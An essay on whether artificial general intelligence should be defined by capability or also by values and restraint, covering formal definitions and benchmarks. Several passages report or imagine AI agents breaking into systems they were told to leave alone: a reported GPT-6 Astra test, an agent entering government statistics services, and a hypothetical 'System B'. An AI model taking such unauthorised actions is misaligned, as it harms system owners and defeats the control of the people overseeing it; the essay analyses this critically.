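# Defining artificial general intelligence by capability or by values, and the no-true-Scotsman problem

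## Capability, values and restraint in the meaning of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most or all of the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Researchers contrast it with "narrow" AI, such as a program that can do little besides play chess. Beyond this rough idea, they disagree on the definition. Most definitions list what the system must be able to do. Some also require good values, sound moral judgement or a habit of refraining from harm, so a very capable but harmful machine would not count as AGI under them.

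Suppose a company builds a system that drafts contracts, reads medical scans, proves theorems and writes software about as well as good professionals in each field. The company has it test the security of a client's network, with written instructions naming the computers it must leave alone. The system finds that the quickest way in is through one of those computers and breaks into it. Someone who defines AGI by ability will still call the system AGI, since the break-in took skill and left its other skills intact. Someone who thinks general intelligence includes knowing when to stop will disagree, though the two may agree on every detail of what the system did. This example is invented, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a similar case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reportedly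 saw an OpenAI model attack targets outside the permitted scope of a test, though only in a simulation and with the model's protective filters switched off.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper warns of an arms race built on self-replicating factories and machine intelligence. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious, or to have any competence beyond what they needed to replace people in such work.

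This capability definition counts a system as AGI by what it can do, regardless of its aims or values. That absence of values is a large part of what worried Gubrud. He observed that people get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars", and that their limits had slowed weapons development. A war machine without people in it would not resist in this way.

The term caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought the title was too provocative because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for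 him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He thought the new name was inexact too, because no real system is wholly general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

The term "AGI" kept some of the implied criticism in the earlier title, "Real AI". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of training computers to master single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was working on something trivial. People have used "AGI" to rank research as well as to describe machines, which may partly explain why they argue over the term.

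*Pathways to AGI* (2026) states that there is no agreed definition of AGI, and that many of the proposed ones come from companies that sell the models and mix features of their own products into the wording. Such a definition is value-laden in the sense that someone's interests or ideals explain why it was chosen, even if it doesn't require the machine to have any values. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example from 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.

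Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of this disagreement to people looking at different facets of intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton credits today's language models with intelligence and understanding, while Yann LeCun ranks them below a house cat because he is thinking of planning and reasoning. Nguyen's facets range from learning and problem-solving to efficiency under limited resources, and all of them concern how well a system thinks or performs. The quarrel over the break-in is about what a system does with its abilities, so it cannot be traced to any of these facets.

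### What a system can do, tends to do and aims at

Researchers who test AI models have lately begun to measure this separately. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the difference informally: capabilities are what a system can do, and propensities are what it "tends" to do. (The plain word "tendency" will serve for "propensity" here.)

The two also behave differently in the mathematics. In the standard model of testing, a capability only ever helps. The chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task is

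$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply the chance changes, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot be right for tendencies, since one can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

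$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ is between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the curve so that its maximum is 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no strength is too great, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

They illustrate this with a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, and a 1% chance of \$500. On average the three options pay \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle one is best. A timid chooser takes the \$10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

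Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether such differences show up in practice by pushing language models from six families towards one extreme or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering questions one knows nothing about. Models with similar capabilities then did predictably better or worse, and forecasts that used both capabilities and tendencies beat forecasts that used only one. This is decent evidence that equally able systems can act differently. It is weaker evidence about break-ins, because none of the four tendencies was a tendency to stay within one's permissions, the researchers induced the differences artificially, and they kept the questions easy so that ability would not get in the way.

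An aim, unlike a tendency, is an outcome that a system steers towards, trying another route if the first one fails. A system can have a tendency without a matching aim. For example, a chatbot may flatter its users because flattery was rewarded in training, not because it is trying to achieve anything by it. A system can also behave alarmingly while pursuing an innocent aim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, which summarises a Live Science report, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian government spending on health care. When it ran into obstacles, it got into a government statistics service and then three more systems. Help Net Security reports that it reached non-public files. Neither account suggests that the agent was seeking anything except the spending figures.

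### Values, moral judgement and restraint

Writers who want AGI to be good as well as able ask for different things, and often run them together.

Values are standards that guide behaviour. Romero and colleagues describe them as socially shared and classify them as tendencies. Their list, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, includes benevolence, power, hedonism and tradition. A system can therefore have values that aren't good, so a definition that requires "values" must specify which ones.

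Moral judgement is the ability to tell what would be right, wrong or permissible in a particular case. It is closer to a capability than to a tendency, because exam questions can measure how good a system is at it, and a high mark does not guarantee that the system will act on its answers.

Restraint is a system's tendency to hold back from harmful or unauthorised actions that it is able to carry out. A program that cannot break into a computer shows no restraint by staying out, and neither does one that a filter or a sealed test environment blocks. Restraint is therefore hard to observe. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Testers see only performance, so a system that declines to hack and one that does not know how may produce the same result on a hacking test.

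Values, judgement and restraint can each be present without the other two. A hospital assistant might give real weight to patients' welfare and open confidential records to find people it could help. It has values, but it lacks judgement because it does not grasp that this wrongs anyone, and it lacks restraint because it would not stop at a locked file. A skilled swindler has only judgement. He knows exactly which of his acts are wrong, and this helps him hide them. A machine trained to halt at every access barrier has only restraint if it has no idea why the barriers are there and gives no weight to anyone's interests.

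The AISI tests contain something like a milder version of the swindler's case. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. This could be sound judgement without restraint, or the excuses could themselves be bad judgement. Either way, the model was judging what it had permission to do, which is only part of judging what is right.

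A system can also cause harm without exceeding its permissions. Gubrud's automated war machine, for example, would stay strictly within its orders but might kill millions. A definition that requires restraint therefore needs to specify whether restraint means avoiding unauthorised action, avoiding harm, or both.

A definition that includes restraint also needs to specify how much. When OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said developers have to find the line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets hard, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A system with too little restraint takes actions it isn't permitted to take, while one with too much gives up even though permitted options remain.

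### Reporting a meaning and choosing one

A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, so it can be wrong. For example, a dictionary would be mistaken if it defined "biscuit" in British usage as a soft bread roll. A stipulative definition fixes a meaning for some purpose. If a railway's conditions of travel define "child" as anyone under sixteen, that definition cannot be mistaken, though a passenger can complain that the rule is unfair or that the word misleads.

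Arguments about AGI use both stipulative and descriptive definitions. Gubrud stipulated a meaning, using the form "by this I mean". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes a descriptive remark by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. This is a claim about usage, so a survey could prove it wrong. Problems arise when someone stipulates a meaning and then addresses an audience that hears the everyday one. That audience includes governments and the largest technology companies, which are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will involve, as Mitchell (2024) points out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*.

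Some claims are true by definition, such as "Every widow has lost a spouse", which follows from the meaning of "widow" and gives no information about how many widows there are or how they live. Others are substantive, such as "Widows live longer than widowers", which the facts could show to be false. "AGI holds back from harm" can be either. It is true by definition for someone who has built restraint into the meaning of "AGI", but for someone who uses a capability definition it is a substantive claim about machines and could well be false. A speaker can switch from the substantive reading to the definitional one when a counterexample turns up, which is the no-true-Scotsman fallacy, named after an example by the philosopher Antony Flew.

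### Systems A, B and C

Three imagined systems illustrate the differences. System B, from the security test, does nearly all expert mental work and breaks into the computer it was supposed to leave alone. System A has the same capabilities and finds the same shortcut, but it sees that the computer is off limits, leaves it alone and tells the client about the weakness. System C holds back as A does but can do far less. It answers routine letters and repairs simple programs. It could guess a weak password, so it stays out of a badly protected machine through restraint rather than inability.

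A and B differ only in restraint, and A and C differ only in capability. Real systems don't differ in just one of these ways, because a system's tendencies affect how well it does its tasks, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found. "Exactly the same capabilities" therefore has to mean that A and B could do the same things if they tried. These descriptions also don't establish which of the three systems anyone can build.

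A capability definition set at the level of expert work counts both A and B as AGI. A values-based definition also requires certain values, moral judgement or restraint, and if it requires restraint, it counts only A. People who disagree about B for this reason may be disagreeing about up to three questions. The first is what the word "AGI" should mean. Usage and the purpose of the word bear on this, but further tests of B will not settle it. The second is what would count as success. A company can call B an AGI and still regard it as a failure because the company set out to build A. The third is whether highly capable systems are safe. That depends on how often such systems turn out like B and what people can do about the ones that do, neither of which changes with the definition of AGI.

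## Definitions of AGI by capability

Capability definitions ignore a system's aims, so each should give Systems A and B the same verdict. But the definitions differ on what counts as ability. Some add up what a system achieves, while others look at how efficiently it learns or how it does on a set of cognitive tests, so a system can pass under one definition and fail under another. Definitions that add up achievements can even rank A below B, because A deliberately leaves some things undone.

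### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered informal definitions of human intelligence from experts and reduced them to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Shane Legg suggested the name "AGI".) An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action.

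In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, earning a dollar if correct and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and switch to another guess.

The formula scores an agent on every such game at once:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

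- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
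- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of the weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because $E$ contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that people already consider using Occam's razor part of intelligence.

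The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do nothing in environments other than chess. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would score higher. A theoretical agent named AIXI, which always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate $K$ in general, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a practical test for it. Legg and Hutter accept this and leave the test to later work.

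*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. The choice of weights matters because, if one agent does better in simple environments and another in complicated ones, changing the weights can reverse their ranking.

### When declining a task looks like failing it

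Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first rewards translating letters and the second rewards planning deliveries. The third rewards harm: the agent collects its reward by emptying strangers' bank accounts. An agent that earns 0.9 in each environment scores

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18\right) = 0.7875.$$

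An equally able agent that declines the third task earns nothing there and scores

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\right) = 0.675.$$

According to the formula, the second agent is less intelligent. Another agent that is willing to empty the accounts but cannot get past the bank's security also scores 0.675. The formula scores restraint and inability the same because $V$ records only the rewards that an agent collects, and neither of these agents collects any in the third environment.

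Redesigning the third environment so that theft lowers the reward would fix the toy case but not the definition, since $E$ contains every computable environment, including those that reward theft. The formula also cannot represent harm. It treats actions and observations only as symbols, and the agent's only goal is to collect reward, so an agent that acts for any other reason is liable to score lower. In an aside, Legg and Hutter describe an agent that acts at random as the least intelligent, at least among agents "not actively trying to perform badly", so they evidently saw that an agent may get a low score because of what it is trying to do.

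The way round this is to measure ability and willingness separately. Let $a$ be the reward that an agent would earn if it tried, and let $w$ be the chance that it tries. If an agent that doesn't try earns nothing, then

$$V = w \times a.$$

In the third environment, the agent that declines has $a = 0.9$ and $w = 0$, while the failed thief has $a = 0$ and $w = 1$, so the product of $a$ and $w$ is zero for both. A score based on $a$ alone is 0.7875 for both able agents and 0.675 for the failed thief, and $w$ can be recorded separately for each agent. A capability definition has to work this way to give Systems A and B the same verdict.

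Measuring $a$ is harder when $w$ is zero. A tester can try to remove the reason for declining the task while keeping it just as difficult, for example by asking the agent to break into a copy of the bank's system that the bank has set up for the test. If an agent that refused the real job succeeds on the copy, it had the ability all along. If it fails or refuses again, the tester learns much less, because the agent may lack the skill or may not believe the system is a copy.

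### Paid work and levels of performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes and criticises this definition. The charter treats benefit to humanity as something to ensure once AGI exists, not as part of the definition. The definition compares systems with humans, and only at work that someone would pay for. It is unclear whether "most" refers to most occupations, most tasks or most of the wages that employers pay. A program that drafted better contracts than any lawyer but needed a lawyer to start and check each one might not count as "highly autonomous".

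Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe two related tests. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that programs can do acceptably. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested asking a system to turn \$100,000 into \$1,000,000 over several months. Both tests score results, so restraint can lower a system's score, as in the toy case. A system that reached the million by insider trading would pass unless somebody added a rule against it, while an equally capable system that traded lawfully might run out of time. Paid work rewards some restraint, since a security firm that breaks into computers it isn't authorized to access may lose its clients. But it does so only if customers notice the harm and object to it, and they may not object to harm done to other people.

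Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, first published by Meredith Morris and colleagues in 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and how general they are, and rejects purely economic measures. The scheme, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, has six levels of performance, from "no AI" at level 0 to "superhuman" at level 5, where a system outperforms everyone. A level 4 or "virtuoso" system performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The table lists Deep Blue as a virtuoso at a narrow task and virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved. The language models of the time were at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI above "no AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the scheme reserves the next level, "Competent AGI", for what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

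Grades let two people agree about a system's level even if they disagree about which level deserves the name "AGI". DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### Learning as the measure

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that definitions like these measure the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill as the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from anything it has met. With enough training data, a developer could make a program highly skilled at almost any task without making it intelligent in this sense. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore use puzzles that people solve easily but that are meant to be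 unfamiliar to the machine.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. This doubt seems reasonable, at least for a word people use to discuss what machines might do to the world. System B may have needed a huge amount of training data to become an expert at computer security, which would lower its rating on Chollet's measure but would not reassure the client.

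### A battery of mental tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure these abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides human cognition into broad abilities, and each of these into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for ten of the broad abilities and gave each ability a tenth of the total score, with 100% signifying AGI.

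| Ability (out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

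The profile is very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Both models have since had successors, which these scores do not cover.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 with methods that penalise weak spots more heavily. Within general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the fifth root, is only 6.3, and is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero score with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture, which gives it an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric mean of 87.1. The choice of average affects how close to AGI a system appears to be, but not which systems count as AGI, because a system needs full marks in everything to reach 100% either way.

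Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. It measures abilities that well-educated people commonly have, and leaves out specialised professional know-how and physical skills. A system could therefore reach 100% and still be unable to replace a tax accountant. A system might also do a great deal of paid work but fall short of 100% because it is bad at keeping a musical beat, an item under auditory processing.

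### The claim that AGI has arrived

The *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) concludes that existing systems already meet a reasonable definition of general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. The commentary sets no exact threshold for "sufficient" and relies on clear cases instead: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

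Chen and colleagues first reject requirements that people themselves would fail, such as being perfect, being able to do every mental task, or being superhuman. They also see no reason why a mind should have to work as a human brain does. They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert performance, including gold-medal results in olympiads, and the top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models meet the lower two. Since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, they see denying it to the models as a double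 standard.

Chen and colleagues argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, though they think autonomy matters for moral responsibility. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system could meet Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI but not OpenAI's, even if everyone agreed about its skills.

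Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, expand on a reply they published in *Nature*. They object that benchmarks test isolated skills under controlled conditions and that developers train models on similar material, so high scores don't show much about how a system handles anything new. This is a good reason to discount test scores. The economic studies they cite are weaker evidence, because the studies date from 2023 to 2025 and their results depend on how quickly firms adopt a technology as well as on what it can do.

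They also argue that correct outputs do not reveal the process behind them. Researchers in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could then do this with photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly. The philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly argues in the comments at Daily Nous that a big enough table of ready-made answers could pass any typed test, and that nobody would think the table was intelligent.

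Their argument about process is hard to reconcile with their complaint that Chen and colleagues have changed the original meaning of AGI. They cite Legg and Hutter for that meaning, but Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside, and their formula would count whatever rewards a table of answers collected. The reply's complaint that economic definitions are also a recent departure is doubtful too, because Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military work.

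Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He says we have no alternative explanation for human cognitive behaviour, but we do have one for a language model's, which is the statistical prediction of text that its designers built into it. To establish AGI, we would need behaviour that this known mechanism could not fully account for. Oddly, a machine would then lose any claim to intelligence once engineers fully understood it, and people might lose theirs too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain. Vannacci could reply that our concept of intelligence came from people, but then the rule would apply only to machines, which is the double standard that Chen and colleagues complain of.

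The critics have a better case about the wording. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, points out that the commentary starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can, and later dismisses the demand for tasks that need a body as a sign of human bias. Having as much general intelligence as some individual person is different from matching people across nearly everything they do, and the commentary's evidence supports the first claim much better than the second.

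### Where ability comes close to judgement

None of these definitions requires a system to be good, but some of them test things that look like judgement or even restraint. The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues tests whether a system avoids confabulation, which means making up facts and presenting them as remembered. Doing this well requires some sense of the limits of its knowledge. Another item, "personalization adherence", tests whether a system remembers a user's rules and corrections and keeps applying them without a reminder. For example, a system that has been asked never to write to clients on Sundays passes if it doesn't write to them on that day.

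Hendrycks and colleagues classify this item under long-term memory because they want to know whether the system has retained the rule. But a system that remembers the rule perfectly and ignores it will also fail. Disobedience can therefore look like forgetting on this test, just as restraint looked like inability when results were measured in the toy case. As before, a tester would have to check separately, for example by asking the system to recite the rule.

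*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* suggests that AGI should also include some metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), such as learning new skills. Knowing when to ask for help could also count. In the security test, it would help the system recognise that it could stop and ask the client whether the forbidden computer was really off limits. But System B might recognise that this was the moment to ask and still carry on because asking would slow it down. A capability definition covers the ability to know when to ask, but not the tendency to do so.

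The judgement that Quattrociocchi and colleagues find missing from language models is mostly judgement about evidence. They describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident answer. Correcting this defect would not make a model kinder, since a fraudster also needs to know how far to trust his information. Salvaggio says that current systems do not behave as if they know the law in ways that matter to legal practice, "such as valuing truth". If knowing the law includes valuing truth, then this test of competence includes at least one value.

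### Values in the choice of a yardstick

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI is value-laden, including those that don't require the machine to have values. They treat intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling a behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviours deserve approval. AGI is also a technology that people propose to build, so defining it raises political and ethical questions about what is worth building and for whom.

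They support this by examining the choices behind existing definitions. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which suggests that other work matters less. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Most tests examine a single system working alone, although one could instead test the intelligence of groups.

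Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are particularly suspicious of definitions that seem neutral. *Levels of AGI* offers a common language for comparing models and assessing risks, but it rejects Suleyman and Bhaskar's money-making test partly because the test might introduce "alignment risks", roughly the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Avoiding those risks must therefore have been one of the paper's aims, though it does not list this aim at the start.

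Universal intelligence is a harder case for the claim that all definitions are value-laden. Legg and Hutter concede that ordinary intelligence tests reflect the culture and values of the people who write them, and claim to avoid this by basing their measure on computation. They still had to choose to measure reward and to give simpler environments more weight. It is less clear that these choices reflect anyone's ethics or politics rather than a taste in mathematics. The claim is very plausible for "economically valuable work" but only weakly supported for the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

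Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize Legg and Hutter's approach mainly for what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. (This is closely related to the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) They suggest that working out which goals are worth pursuing could itself be a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could question its assignments, and they ask whether people would prefer it to one that is completely subservient.

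The values that lead someone to choose a definition of AGI are different from any values that the definition requires of a machine. Values come into every definition, but that doesn't by itself justify requiring good values of the machine. Health officials track how fast a virus spreads because they care about people's lives, and their measure doesn't require anything good of the virus. Gubrud's worry about an arms race likewise shaped his definition, which doesn't require the machine to have any values. David Danks, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, says in Johnson's article that the very idea of "better" should have ethics and safety "baked in". He said this about the future that people are building with AI, and it is compatible with a definition of general intelligence that includes neither.

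The point about thick concepts does not close the gap either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AGI involves a standard of "good machine behavior", but "good" can mean skilful or morally good. An expert can admire a good forgery without approving of forgers. Even if intelligence includes the ability to judge goals, a machine could correctly conclude that its task was not worth doing and do it anyway. To rule this out, a definition would have to set requirements for the machine's conduct as well as its judgement.

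The argument from value-ladenness answers the objection that values-based definitions bring values into a subject that was free of them. Supporters of these definitions still have to show that a values condition would make "AGI" a more useful word for some purpose. Someone who wants a name for machines worth building has a reason to exclude System B, but someone who wants the word to serve as a warning has a reason to include it, because B is the system that people most need to be warned about.

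## Definitions of AGI that require values or restraint

Definitions of AGI that set conditions on a machine's values differ widely in what they require. One proposal requires the machine to share the values of human society, while another requires it to be able to reject any values people have given it. System B, the expert system that breaks into the forbidden computer, therefore does not obviously fail a values-based definition.

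### Values that move a machine to act

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes five requirements for AGI and a way to test for them. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".) The machine must handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, understand causes, have a real or virtual body, and have values that align with human ones.

Peng and colleagues begin their case for including values with the need to act independently. A household robot will eventually meet something nobody trained it for, such as a crying baby on the floor or a hundred-dollar bill lying next to spilled coffee. Without instructions, it has to set itself a task, and it needs a reason to prefer comforting the baby to throwing the money away. Peng and colleagues call the source of such preferences a value system. It need not be moral, since a preference for blue over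 red or for tidiness counts. So far, the argument shows only that a machine that sets its own tasks needs preferences of some sort, and System B could have many of those.

The moral part is a further condition, that the machine's actions match "the values of human society, rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations". Peng and colleagues say that people could then trust the machine, and that the purpose of developing AGI is to serve human society. These are good reasons to build such a machine, but they don't show that a machine with other values would be less general.

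Peng and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2023 were AGI, partly because they did not set their own tasks under a value system aligned with society's. Agents now choose many of their own steps, as the one that got into the Australian statistics service did, but someone still gave that agent its task.

The test takes place in simulated rooms. The testers measure abilities by setting tasks, and measure values by setting no clear goal and watching what the machine does. For example, if a cup is about to fall off a table, a machine that moves it unasked shows that it values safety. The result is a profile of six levels, one for each of five abilities and one for values. The value scale rises from survival needs to the good of the group.

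System B might well move the cup. Its fault appears when a rule blocks its goal, and a test without a clear goal may never create that situation. Peng and colleagues come closer to testing restraint when they ask whether a machine should obey a small child who wants sharp scissors, because the right response is to hold back. They also want separate systems to regulate and constrain the machine, so they evidently would not rely on its values alone to keep people safe.

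*Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk about later work in Beijing, describes TongTong, a simulated little girl driven by "her own value system with desires and goals". A machine's own desires could conflict with society's values, so having a value system is a separate condition from having an aligned one. Goertzel says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standardised environments like the Tong test's are useful for trying out unfinished systems, but that nobody should treat them as "definitive measurement devices".

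### Moral behaviour as the highest threshold

The Hornet, a newsletter by a chief executive who also researches AGI, responded to Brockman's and Huang's announcements in September 2026 by dividing AGI into four thresholds. AGI 1 is the ability to reason and combine knowledge, AGI 2 to act in the world and produce results, and AGI 3 to experience an inner self, especially consciousness. AGI 4, or "normative intelligence", is the ability to "exhibit social, cultural, and moral behaviour". The author judges that AI has met AGI 1, is progressing towards AGI 2, only imitates AGI 3 and has not begun on AGI 4.

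The scheme therefore defines its lower thresholds by capability and only the top one by values. System B reaches AGI 1 whatever its values. The author does not see the arrival of AGI 1 as good news about safety, and warns in the newsletter of powerful reasoning without morality or responsibility.

The wording of AGI 4 is a problem because it requires an ability to exhibit moral behaviour, which even a swindler has and uses whenever appearing honest will help him. System B has the same capabilities as System A, so it could also behave morally. To separate them, AGI 4 would have to require that the machine usually behaves morally. The order of the thresholds is also odd, because if a machine has to pass them in sequence, one with no inner experience could never reach AGI 4, however well it behaved.

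The newsletter bases its verdict on AGI 1 on benchmarks. For AGI 3, its author questioned chatbots closely about their inner lives. The newsletter describes no test for AGI 4, so its claim that AI has none of it is mostly an impression.

### The ability to reject a goal

In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) proposes adding two conditions to any serious definition of AGI. Epistemic generality is the ability to re-examine and correct one's picture of the world, including one's basic starting assumptions. Normative generality is the ability to re-examine "the goals and value structure" one has been given, and to recognise when a goal is destructive, incoherent or not worth pursuing.

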